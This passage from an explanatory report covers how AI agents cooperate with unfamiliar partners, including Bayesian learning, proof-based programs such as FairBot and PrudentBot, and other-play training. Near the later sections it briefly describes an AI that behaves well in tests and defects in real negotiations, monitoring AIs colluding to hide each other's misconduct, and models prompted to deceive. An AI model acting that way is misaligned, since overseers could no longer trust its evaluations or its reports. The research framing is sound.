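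The AI's design thus partly determines its partner class. If retailers deploy AIs that follow, hauliers have a reason to deploy bullies. The imitate-then-commit algorithm could create a similar incentive, because a partner that is tough during the short imitation phase may influence the permanent commitment that follows.

DiGiovanni and Tewari simulated this kind of selection by letting more successful algorithms become more common in each generation. Averaged over 1,000 runs, LAFF took over the whole population. They scored each algorithm by its result in the worse of its two roles, which favors algorithms that do well with their own copies. In the tournament, a bully paired with a Q-learner was also an equilibrium. If both developers chose the bully, they would earn only 0.48 and 0.44.

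Deterrence works only if other developers notice it and respond. A haulier that uses the same fixed software with every customer won't change it just because one retailer's AI punishes it, so the retailer would earn more by yielding. A large retailer whose AI deals with hundreds of hauliers has more reason to accept losses now in return for better partners later.

Both sides also need similar ideas of fairness. Suppose the security values are 0 and the firms can either gain 5 each or gain 3 for the retailer and 9 for the haulier. LAFF treats the equal split as fair, but a haulier's AI built to maximize the total would insist on the unequal one. With its threshold at 5, LAFF would punish this as exploitation, even though the haulier's developers might consider it fair.

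## Can a probability distribution over partners replace a fixed class?

LAFF works through its targets in a fixed order, even if its developers know which kinds of partner are common. A Bayesian AI uses that knowledge. Before the first round, it gives each partner strategy a probability, and these probabilities form its prior. After each round, it multiplies each strategy's probability by the chance that the strategy would have produced the partner's latest move, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It plays a best response to the weighted mixture, taking into account future rewards and what it can still learn about the partner.

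A prior over partners still defines a partner class, which consists of every strategy the prior gives a positive probability. If a strategy starts with probability zero, Bayesian updating keeps it at zero whatever the partner does. A Bayesian AI is also a learning algorithm, so the impossibility theorem for forgiving partners applies to it whatever its prior.

A probability distribution changes how the AI weighs one partner against another. With the two partners that never forgive a wrong opening, tossing a coin gave the best worst-case guarantee, 3/2 a round. If the retailer's developers believe that 90% of hauliers insist on left, their AI should play left. It then averages 1.9 a round across all hauliers but only 1 with the other 10%. If they think both kinds are equally common, the average drops to 3/2, the same as the worst-case guarantee. Some training methods look for this least favorable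 prior.

### Three types of haulier

Suppose the retailer's AI plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a haulier and considers three types of haulier equally likely. A reciprocator copies the AI's last move in 90% of rounds and does the opposite in the rest. Whatever the AI does, a hard haulier defects in 90% of rounds and a soft one cooperates in 90%. The AI cooperates once, and the haulier cooperates in the next round. Then the AI defects once, and the haulier defects in the next round.

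| | Reciprocator | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| After the haulier answers cooperation with cooperation | 47.4% | 5.3% | 47.4% |
| After the haulier answers defection with defection | 81.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The AI had to defect to learn this much, because reciprocators and soft hauliers respond to cooperation in the same way. It now expects 1.65 a round from always cooperating and 1.35 from always defecting, so it goes back to cooperating.

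If the prior leaves out the reciprocator but the real haulier is one, the AI always defects and never discovers its mistake, like the earlier learner that considered only fixed strategies. It becomes almost certain that it has met a hard haulier, and it earns 1.2 a round when it could have earned 1.8.

### What a grain of truth guarantees

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider an infinitely repeated game in which every agent learns in this way and knows its own payoffs. They assume that no agent's beliefs rule out anything the actual strategies have a positive chance of producing. Each agent's forecasts then become accurate, and play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The simplest way to satisfy this assumption is for each agent to give the other's actual strategy some positive probability,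 however small, which they call a grain of truth.

A grain is enough because it limits the total forecasting error over the whole game. If the partner's true strategy has prior probability w, the AI gives every possible history at least w times its true probability. For a partner with two moves, the expected sum of the squared gaps between the forecast and the true probability of a move is then at most ½ ln(1/w). With a prior of one in a million, this limit is about 6.9, so the AI's forecast can be off by ten percentage points or more in at most about 690 rounds on average, even if the game never ends. Those rounds can come late. For example, a haulier whose strategy is to change its terms in the tenth year can still surprise the AI then.

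Accurate forecasts don't ensure a good outcome. *Belief Learning*, a survey of this research, stresses that agents learn to forecast only what happens, and may stay wrong about how a partner would react to moves they never make. Suppose each of two AIs thinks the other is a grim trigger with probability 60% and an unconditional cooperator with probability 40%. In the long run, defecting would earn 1 a round against a grim trigger and 3 against an unconditional cooperator, or 1.8 on average, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Both AIs therefore cooperate forever, and neither learns whether the other would punish defection. In the coordination game, two AIs that are each sure enough that the other always plays B will likewise stay at (B, B).

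### When both agents learn

Kalai and Lehrer assume the grain of truth, and it is hard to say where it would come from. If the haulier's AI is Bayesian like the retailer's, each AI's strategy depends on its prior about the other, and that prior has to cover the strategy the other AI derives from its own prior.

Simple classes fail this test. If each AI considers only fixed strategies, the best response to what it has learned is a form of fictitious play, which is not a fixed strategy. Each AI is then wrongly certain that its partner is simpler than itself. If each AI considers only partners that remember k rounds, it must remember more than k rounds to respond well, because it has to keep track of which partner it seems to have.

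*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small class of strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, taken from Kalai and Lehrer's work, that contains a best response to any prior over the class. Each member cooperates up to some round and defects from then on, and defects forever once anyone else has defected. For example, an AI that expects its partner to start defecting in round 50 does best to start in round 49, as another member of the class would. But the class contains no partner that ever forgives a defection, and both AIs must know which game they are playing.

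### Evil twins

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, identified a general obstacle to finding richer classes, and Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved a stronger version. Take the set of strategies that each agent's partner considers possible. The theorem concerns three properties one would like these sets to have:

- *Learnability.* If both agents play strategies from the sets, each learns to forecast the other's moves.
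- *Diversity.* If a strategy is in one of the sets, so are certain simple variations on it, such as the same rule with the moves relabeled. For every strategy that randomizes, there is also a deterministic one that uses only moves to which the original gives at least some minimum probability.
- *Consistency.* Each agent has a near-best response to its own beliefs among the strategies that its partner considers possible. (This has nothing to do with low external regret.)

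In a large class of games, no beliefs give the sets all three properties. The proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. Suppose two lorries share a depot with two doors, and each firm gains 1 if they use different doors and loses 1 if they use the same one. The evil twin of any deterministic strategy for the retailer's lorry is a copy used by the haulier's lorry, so both lorries use the same door every day. If the retailer's AI could learn to forecast the copy, it would change doors, because its own strategy always loses against the copy. So if the AI considers the copy possible and can learn to forecast it, the original strategy can't have been a best response to its beliefs. Diversity puts an evil twin of every strategy into the partner's set, which leaves no best responses.

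For patient agents, the proof works only for games in which an agent must randomize to reach its security value. The coordination game is one. In Chicken, an agent can reach that value by always yielding, so the theorem covers only agents that care little about later rounds. The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the better move in a single round whatever the partner does.

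Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that an agent only needs to be able to learn the strategies in the set that an optimizing partner would play. This weaker requirement removes the conflict in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, which matter most here. The theorem also leaves open whether play converges. Variants of fictitious play converge in many games, although each agent using them is wrong about what the other is doing.

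### Payoffs that nobody knows exactly

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) places no restrictions on the agents' priors. Its main example is matching pennies, in which one agent wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Neither agent knows exactly how much the other values each outcome.

Suppose the retailer's AI wins when the two choices match and is about to play heads for certain. If the haulier's AI forecasts this, it will play tails. But if the retailer's AI had forecast that, it would not have chosen heads. Both can forecast well only if they randomize, and an agent that maximizes its payoff exactly will randomize only when heads and tails have the same expected payoff.

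The retailer's AI is almost never exactly indifferent between heads and tails. Suppose a match on tails is worth 1 to the retailer, a match on heads is worth 1.02, and a mismatch is worth nothing. The AI is then indifferent only if it forecasts heads with probability 1/2.02, or about 49.505%. After ten rounds there are 1,048,576 possible histories, so its beliefs can produce at most that many forecasts, while the value of a match on heads could be any number in some interval. The chance that one of those forecasts makes the AI indifferent is therefore zero.

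This argument is enough for agents that care only about the current round. Patient agents could respond to each other in complicated but predictable ways, so Foster and Young need a longer proof. They show that two patient agents who forecast each other well would have to randomize for many rounds in a row. This would require playing heads in all of those rounds to be worth exactly as much as playing tails in all of them, which also has probability zero.

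Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which both players randomize over all their moves in every equilibrium. Each player's payoffs are changed slightly at random, once at the start, and only that player knows the change. For almost all such payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't settle near a Nash equilibrium.

The result is less discouraging for cooperation than it sounds, because two AIs that have settled on (A, A) in the coordination game have no need to randomize. The proof also depends on exact maximization, so it doesn't apply to an AI that mixes its moves whenever they are nearly equal in value. The result applies most directly when interests conflict and each side can gain from being unpredictable.

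### A class that contains its own best responses

If each AI forecasts the other by simulating it, the retailer's program runs the haulier's, which runs the retailer's, and neither ever finishes. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) avoids this regress with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. For instance, a program can query whether another program is more than 50% likely to play left after a given history. The oracle's answer must be correct if the true probability is above or below 50%, but it may be random if the probability is exactly 50%.

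The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. A program could ask the oracle whether it is more likely to play left or right, then play whichever move the oracle calls less likely. Any definite answer would be false. If the oracle instead tosses a fair coin, the program plays left half the time, so neither move is more likely and a random answer is allowed.

The partner class then consists of every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, which includes everything an ordinary computer can do. It also contains a strategy that behaves like a prior over the whole class, and a best response to that prior. To find the best response, a program queries the oracle to compare the values of two moves. If the values are equal, the program follows the oracle's random answer, so even agents that maximize exactly can randomize in matching pennies.

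Wyeth and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one. If all agents know the repeated game and give every strategy in the class some probability, their play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

When the agents don't know the game, a purely Bayesian agent may never try a move it believes is dangerous. The guarantee therefore covers agents that use Thompson sampling. Such an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. The probability that each agent is playing a near-best response approaches 1, even if the agents start unaware that others exist.

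Neither impossibility result rules this out. Nachbar's diversity condition fails because the class contains randomizing strategies with no suitable deterministic counterpart. One of them chooses a different move in round t from the t-th program on a list of all programs, so every deterministic program in the class disagrees with it somewhere. Foster and Young's argument does not apply here because it assumes payoffs drawn from a continuous range, while this class allows only payoffs that a program can specify. The oracle also influences the agents' beliefs enough to make two moves exactly equal in value.

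A developer could not build such an agent exactly. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can print an endless series of guesses that converge on the right answer. But nobody can tell how close the latest guess is, so the result provides no time allowance T₀.

All the agents must also share one oracle. Many oracles are possible, and they lead agents to expect different things of one another, so sharing one amounts to sharing a very detailed convention. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general, but suggest that it might suit members of a common culture. Two firms that have never exchanged designs have no obvious way to ensure that their agents share an oracle.

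Even with a shared oracle, agents may reach an equilibrium without cooperating. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that two Thompson samplers in the repeated prisoner's dilemma may settle on permanent defection, because that is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

### Agents that predict themselves

The AIs considered so far have beliefs about their partners but treat their own next move as a free choice, unconnected to what the partner will do. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they forecast their own actions along with everything else. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what a similar agent will choose. Agents might be similar because they share origins, as when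 two firms deploy the same base model, or because separate training led them to the same solution.

Suppose the retailer's AI assigns probability r to the haulier's AI making the same move as it does. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, the retailer's AI expects 2r from cooperating and r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r from defecting, so it cooperates if r is above 3/4. Against an exact copy, r is 1, so cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1.

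This reasoning is controversial. It holds under evidential decision theory, because cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate too, but not under causal decision theory, because the AI's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents, given a grain of truth, converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's strategy is close to a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the agents are. These beliefs can still be wrong about moves the agents never make, so mutual cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. The paper secures the grain of truth with a reflective oracle and a prior that covers every computable universe and favors simple ones. A universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents,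 so the prior gives similar agents more weight from the start. No developer could run such agents, so they serve as an ideal to compare real systems with.

### When every listed type is wrong

In practice, a developer writes a short list of types, and probably none of them describes the real partner exactly. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) examines when an AI that works from such a list can still do its task as well as possible, even though the types are inaccurate.

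Suppose that in the coordination game the AI's list has two types, one that plays A in 90% of rounds and one that plays B in 90%. The real haulier chooses at random each day, playing A at a frequency that differs from both. The AI comes to believe the haulier is whichever type is closer, so it settles on "mostly A" if the haulier plays A more than half the time and on "mostly B" otherwise. But a match on A is worth twice as much as a match on B, so A is the better move as long as the haulier plays it more than a third of the time. If the haulier plays A between a third and half of the time, the AI therefore plays B when A would be better.

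| How often the haulier plays A | Type the AI comes to believe in | AI earns per round | Best response earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Mostly A | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 40% | Mostly B | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 20% | Mostly B | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Neither type matches the partner in any row, yet the AI loses nothing in two of them. A wrong type does no harm if it leads the AI to make the same moves it would make if it knew the partner's true type. The AI does lose when the partner falls between a third and a half, because the best move for the nearest type is then wrong for the actual partner.

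The AI can be confident in a listed type even when that type is wrong. If the 40% haulier plays A in 8 of the first 20 rounds, the AI is 99.98% sure of "mostly B", because updating only compares the listed types with one another. Albrecht and colleagues therefore also test during the interaction whether a type fits the data at all. A simple test would work in this example, since a haulier that plays A in 10% of rounds has about a 0.04% chance of playing it 8 or more times in 20.

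Such a test detects false types, including harmless ones. With the 70% haulier, 14 A's in 20 rounds would also be grounds for suspicion, because a "mostly A" haulier would play A 14 times or fewer only about 1% of the time, yet the AI is already playing the best response. The test can also miss the most harmful mistakes. The AI that took a reciprocator for a hard haulier would pass it every time, because its own defections produced exactly the data it expected. To catch that error, it would have to cooperate for a while even though its beliefs favour defecting.

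If the test rejects every type on the list, updating gives the agent no basis for choosing what to do next. *fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, mentions infra-Bayesianism as a possible remedy. In this theory, an agent may use partial models, which describe some features of a partner and leave the rest open. A partial model of the 40% haulier might specify only that the haulier plays A at least 35% of the time. That is enough for the agent to choose A, because A then earns at least 0.7 a round and B earns at most 0.65.

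## What can be guaranteed when agents can read each other's code?

In the cases so far, the AI could learn about its partner only from the partner's moves, and it might make an unforgivable move before it knew what kind of partner it had. That risk disappears if the AI can read its partner's program before the first round. Researchers study such cases in open-source game theory, mostly using a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

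### Submitting a program instead of a move

In a program game, each developer submits a program that receives the other program's code and then chooses a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither developer could earn more by submitting a different one. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows that such programs can cooperate even in a single round. Both developers submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

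With the payoffs used so far, each side then earns 2. The haulier no longer gains by defecting, because if its developers submit any other program, the retailer's program defects and the haulier gets at most 1.

Tennenholtz also proves more generally that a program equilibrium between two agents can produce any pair of expected payoffs they could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each gets at least its security value. Mutual defection also meets this condition, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it.

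The copy-recogniser never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but its partner class contains only exact copies of itself. If the haulier's developers rename a variable, both programs defect. The two firms would have to agree on the exact text in advance, much as agents that can't read each other's source code would have to agree on a secret code.

### Cooperating with whatever provably cooperates

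FairBot cooperates with many more partners. It searches for a proof that its partner will cooperate with it, cooperates if one exists, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, for these proofs. Peano arithmetic can also express facts about programs once we encode the programs as numbers.

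A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with a partner that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable if Peano arithmetic proves only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. The proof that they cooperate uses Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. The theorem states that if a system that includes Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

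1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true.
3. Arithmetic can prove step 2 by examining the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

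The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let P be "A and B", and let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then arithmetic can also prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. By step 2, P is then true. So if L is provable, P is true, which is equivalent to L. This argument is a proof of L, so L is provable and P follows.

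The outcome depends on what the program does when it finds no proof. A more trusting program might cooperate unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, because the same argument now gives them a proof of mutual defection.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also settles what happens when this program meets FairBot, which *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) had left open. Neither program refers to payoffs, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. FairBot is unexploitable, so it must be the one that defects. It earns 3, and the trusting program earns nothing.

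### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. PrudentBot keeps FairBot's condition and cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against a program that always defects.

The second proof needs stronger axioms. FairBot defects against a permanent defector because it can't find a proof that the defector cooperates. If the axioms contradicted each other, they would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires assuming the axioms are consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds it as an axiom for this check.

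The table lists the payoff of the program in the row first:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Copy-recogniser | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Always defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Copy-recogniser | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

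PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and does at least as well as FairBot in every column. Both programs respond only to their partner's behavior, so they also cooperate with a FairBot written in another programming language.

Whether a cooperative AI *should* defect against a trusting partner is a separate question. Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against unconditional cooperators by comparing them to a cold virus, which could make its host sicker but doesn't. Nobody feels obliged to spread the virus in return. The comparison seems weaker when the unconditional cooperator acts for a person, such as a haulier whose AI always reports its capacity truthfully.

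### When the search for a proof has a limit

No program can decide in general whether a proof exists, so a working FairBot must limit its search to proofs of some maximum length k. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for these limited searches. Two limited FairBots still cooperate if k is large enough. They are unexploitable for every k, since a proof's reliability doesn't depend on its length.

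If the shortest proof that a partner will cooperate has more than k symbols, FairBot defects even though the partner would have cooperated. The search is also hopelessly slow if the program tries every possible text, because an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰¹ texts of 1,000 symbols.

A limited program also has trouble proving that another program's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects. No such proof can exist, because the program would cooperate if it found one, making the proved statement false. The program therefore defects, but no proof of that fact fits within k symbols.

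PrudentBot's second condition requires this kind of proof, and a limited program can't avoid the difficulty by adding an axiom. Duclaux and colleagues trace the problem to an open question about how long a proof must be to show that no contradiction can be proved within a given number of symbols. They worked through all 36 pairings of eight programs and verified the results with the proof checker Lean. In two pairings, both involving a limited FairBot, the outcome still depends on a question of this kind.

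### Running the partner's program

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses simulation instead of proofs. Its program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how its partner's program would respond to its code and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. With ε = 1%, this chain stops after 100 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies that move, so both agents cooperate. The rule resembles tit-for-tat, except that it copies the partner's simulated move instead of the partner's move in the previous round.

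Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q when it meets this program. At ε = 1%, the program's expected payoff is 0.99 + 1.01q and the partner's is 1.02 + 0.98q. The partner does best by always cooperating, which gives both of them 2. The program can be exploited slightly, since it sometimes cooperates with a partner that always defects, but its expected payoff is at least 0.99 against any partner whose program finishes running.

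A larger ε makes the simulations shorter but weakens the partner's incentive to cooperate. If ε is above 1/2, the partner would do better to defect. With the payoffs in Oesterheld's later paper, the limit is 2/3.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the simulator and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot can prove that the simulator will cooperate if FairBot does, and Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate. PrudentBot would not cooperate with the simulator, because the simulator occasionally cooperates with a defector, so Oesterheld relaxes PrudentBot's second condition to require defection only with probability θ or more. The two then cooperate as long as θ is at most 1 − ε. Developers who chose different methods could therefore still cooperate without agreeing on a convention, unless one of them chose the copy-recogniser.

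Simulation becomes harder with three agents, because each run starts two more unless it stops immediately. If the chance of stopping, ε, is 1%, each run starts 1.98 more on average, so the number of runs grows exponentially. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go.

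With shared random numbers, such programs can support any feasible payoffs that give each agent more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs can. In Chicken, for example, two programs that randomize separately can't both get more than about 2.08, while a shared coin toss would give them 2.5 each.

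### Is one program best against every partner?

For any program X, someone can write a partner that cooperates with every program except X, so no program can earn the most possible against every partner. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program would cooperate with one that always defects. Against TrollBot, FairBot earns 1 and a program that always cooperates earns 2.

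Such spiteful partners remain even if we consider only *modal agents*, whose moves depend solely on what they can prove about how their partner behaves towards them and towards simpler programs. TrollBot is itself a modal agent. The class also contains versions of FairBot that are slow to cooperate, and any modal agent that defects against a program that always defects will fail to cooperate with a slow enough FairBot.

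Whether a program is exploitable can depend on the class of its partners. JustBot cooperates with any program that it can prove would cooperate with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because to a modal agent it behaves exactly like FairBot. But a program that cooperates only if its partner's source code is identical to FairBot's will exploit JustBot.

Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, and they think PrudentBot is good enough for the partners one might expect. Duclaux and colleagues compared a fixed list of eight programs, which included the limited FairBot but not PrudentBot. They found equilibria with full cooperation, partial cooperation and complete defection. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both developers submitted FairBot with probability at least 1/9.

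In their simulations of selection among these programs, every population ended in full cooperation. When they added two programs that made exceptions for particular partners, 97.5% of populations did.

### Would firms let each other read their code?

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses two charitable funds to illustrate cooperation between open-source programs. The funds might publish their code because donors demand it or because outsiders could find bugs. A retailer and a haulier have less reason to publish theirs, since it might reveal the worst terms each would accept. Even if they exchanged code, each would need assurance that the other was running the code it had shared. Barasz and colleagues themselves call the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial.

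Access to a large neural network's code may not be enough to prove anything about what it will do. This is a serious problem for FairBot, but less so for the simulator, which only has to run its partner. A firm could perhaps provide a sealed copy of its AI for the simulator to run.

Limited access helps only if it reveals how the AI will behave. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can change its program's move in any way without changing what the other side observes, equilibria without randomization produce the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, a haulier's AI that can tell a test from a real negotiation could cooperate in every test and then defect in the real negotiation.

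Partial information can still be enough. In simulations with the same eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much of the uncertainty about a partner's identity a signal removed. Each program cooperated if it gave a high enough probability to partners with which it would normally cooperate. When the signals reflected how programs behaved, full cooperation became an equilibrium at these levels:

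| Probability required before cooperating | Uncertainty the signal must remove |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

A program that acts on such signals can be wrong about its partner, so unlike FairBot, it can be exploited. The paper mainly warns that the cooperation may be unwelcome. If one AI's job is to report another's misconduct, mutual cooperation means they cover for each other.

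### Language models that read and write strategies

People have found it hard to write programs that make good use of a partner's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the three best entries ignored the other program's code and moved at random. Language models may be better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string.

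This question is easier than the one FairBot has to answer, because the unconditional cooperator doesn't read its partner's code or respond to its partner's moves. A model that gets one strategy in eight wrong also can't provide FairBot's guarantee, but it can be used to assess programs that nobody has a short proof about.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds, and before each new stage, the model could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Each prompt told the model either to maximize its payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to use deception where that helped. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

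The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their partners. The programs analyzed their partner's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and came to resemble tit-for-tat. When the model had a history of moves, it relied mostly on that history instead of the code.

When the researchers simulated competition among the three types, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximizers took over the population. The same model wrote every program, so the results are weak evidence about partners from other developers.

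Glass replaced programs with strategies written in ordinary language. In each encounter, one player read the other's strategy, then chose whether to split a sum equally or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 made this choice by reading both strategies and applying the deciding player's. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

Mirror, which shares only with strategies that would share with it, scored highest. Eight of the nine strategies shared with Mirror, while five shared with the strategy that always shared and one shared with the strategy that always took everything. Two other high-scoring strategies took from each other because their rules for treating overly generous strategies conflicted. One punished any strategy that shared with exploiters, and the other punished any strategy that would take from an unconditional sharer.

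When Mirror meets its own copy, the rule "share if they would share with me" is consistent with both agents sharing and with both taking. Löb's theorem resolves this circularity for FairBot, but here Claude had to choose an interpretation, and it chose sharing. Because the same model interpreted the rule for both copies, they were bound to agree. If the retailer and the haulier each used their own model, one might interpret the rule as "share" and the other as "take".

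## How do developers choose the partners an AI is trained with?

Developers who can't read a partner's code or list its possible strategies can still train their AI with stand-ins for that partner. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network plays a game many times and shifts towards the behavior that produced the most reward. Developers usually don't write down a partner class, so the partners the network learns to work with in training define it by default. Loftin and colleagues therefore list constructing training partners as one of the main difficulties of this approach.

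The easiest choice is self-play, but it produces arbitrary conventions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots that avoid collisions by swerving. Robots that trained together swerve compatibly, but each training run settles on left or right by chance, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

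### Two versions of the problem

In ad hoc teamwork, which Peter Stone and others set out as a research problem in 2010, an agent joins partners it has never met and can't coordinate with in advance. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, state the aim as finding the strategy π that earns the most on average over partners φ from an unknown distribution ψ:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\psi}\big[V(\pi,\phi)\big]\qquad\text{where}\qquad V(\mathrm{BR}(\phi),\phi)\ \ge\ K\ \text{ for every partner }\phi$$

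V is the team's payoff and BR(φ) is the best response to φ. The condition on the right requires every partner to be competent, meaning that some agent could earn at least K with it. This excludes a haulier's AI that refuses every delivery, since no retailer could reach K with it.

The zero-shot coordination problem includes the designers' choice of training method. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagine several firms whose self-driving cars will meet in unfamiliar traffic. The firms can't agree on how their cars will behave, but they can agree on a training method. The cars have no time to learn about one another, so the firms must choose a method that gives each of them a strategy that works at the first meeting.

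A game with ten levers shows how much the two problems differ. Two agents each pull one lever, once. If they pull the same lever, they get a reward of 1, or 0.9 if it is one particular lever. The other nine levers are identical, and the agents have no shared names for them.

Self-play agents settle on one of the nine levers, so an ad hoc agent that expects to meet them should also pull one of the nine, and it will match about 11% of the time. But if every designer wants a strategy that strangers will also find, they should all choose the odd lever and earn 0.9.

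### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, finds the odd lever by training. It looks for a pair of strategies that does well even when someone scrambles the labels for one of the agents:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[V(\pi_1,\,g(\pi_2))\big]$$

Here g is a random relabeling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, it can shuffle the nine identical levers but can't move the odd one. If both agents always pull lever 3, the shuffle makes the second agent equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the pair's expected payoff is 1/9. If both pull the odd lever with probability p, their expected payoff is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is highest at p = 1. In practice, each agent sees its own shuffled version of the game in every training episode.

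In Hu and colleagues' experiment, other-play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with separately trained partners. Self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with such partners. They also tested the two methods in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. Other-play agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with separately trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with people.

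Hu and colleagues argue that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other method earns more when both designers use it. Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which assumes that only one strategy does best under the shuffling. There can be several, and they may not work well with each other.

Suppose two agents try to choose the same one of two identical levers in each of two rounds, and they see each other's choices after the first. If they match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Both rules work however the levers are labeled, so other-play rates them equally. One training run may learn to repeat and another to switch. Agents from these two runs would then choose different levers in the second round whenever they matched in the first. Most people would probably repeat,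 but the other-play objective doesn't favor repeating over switching.

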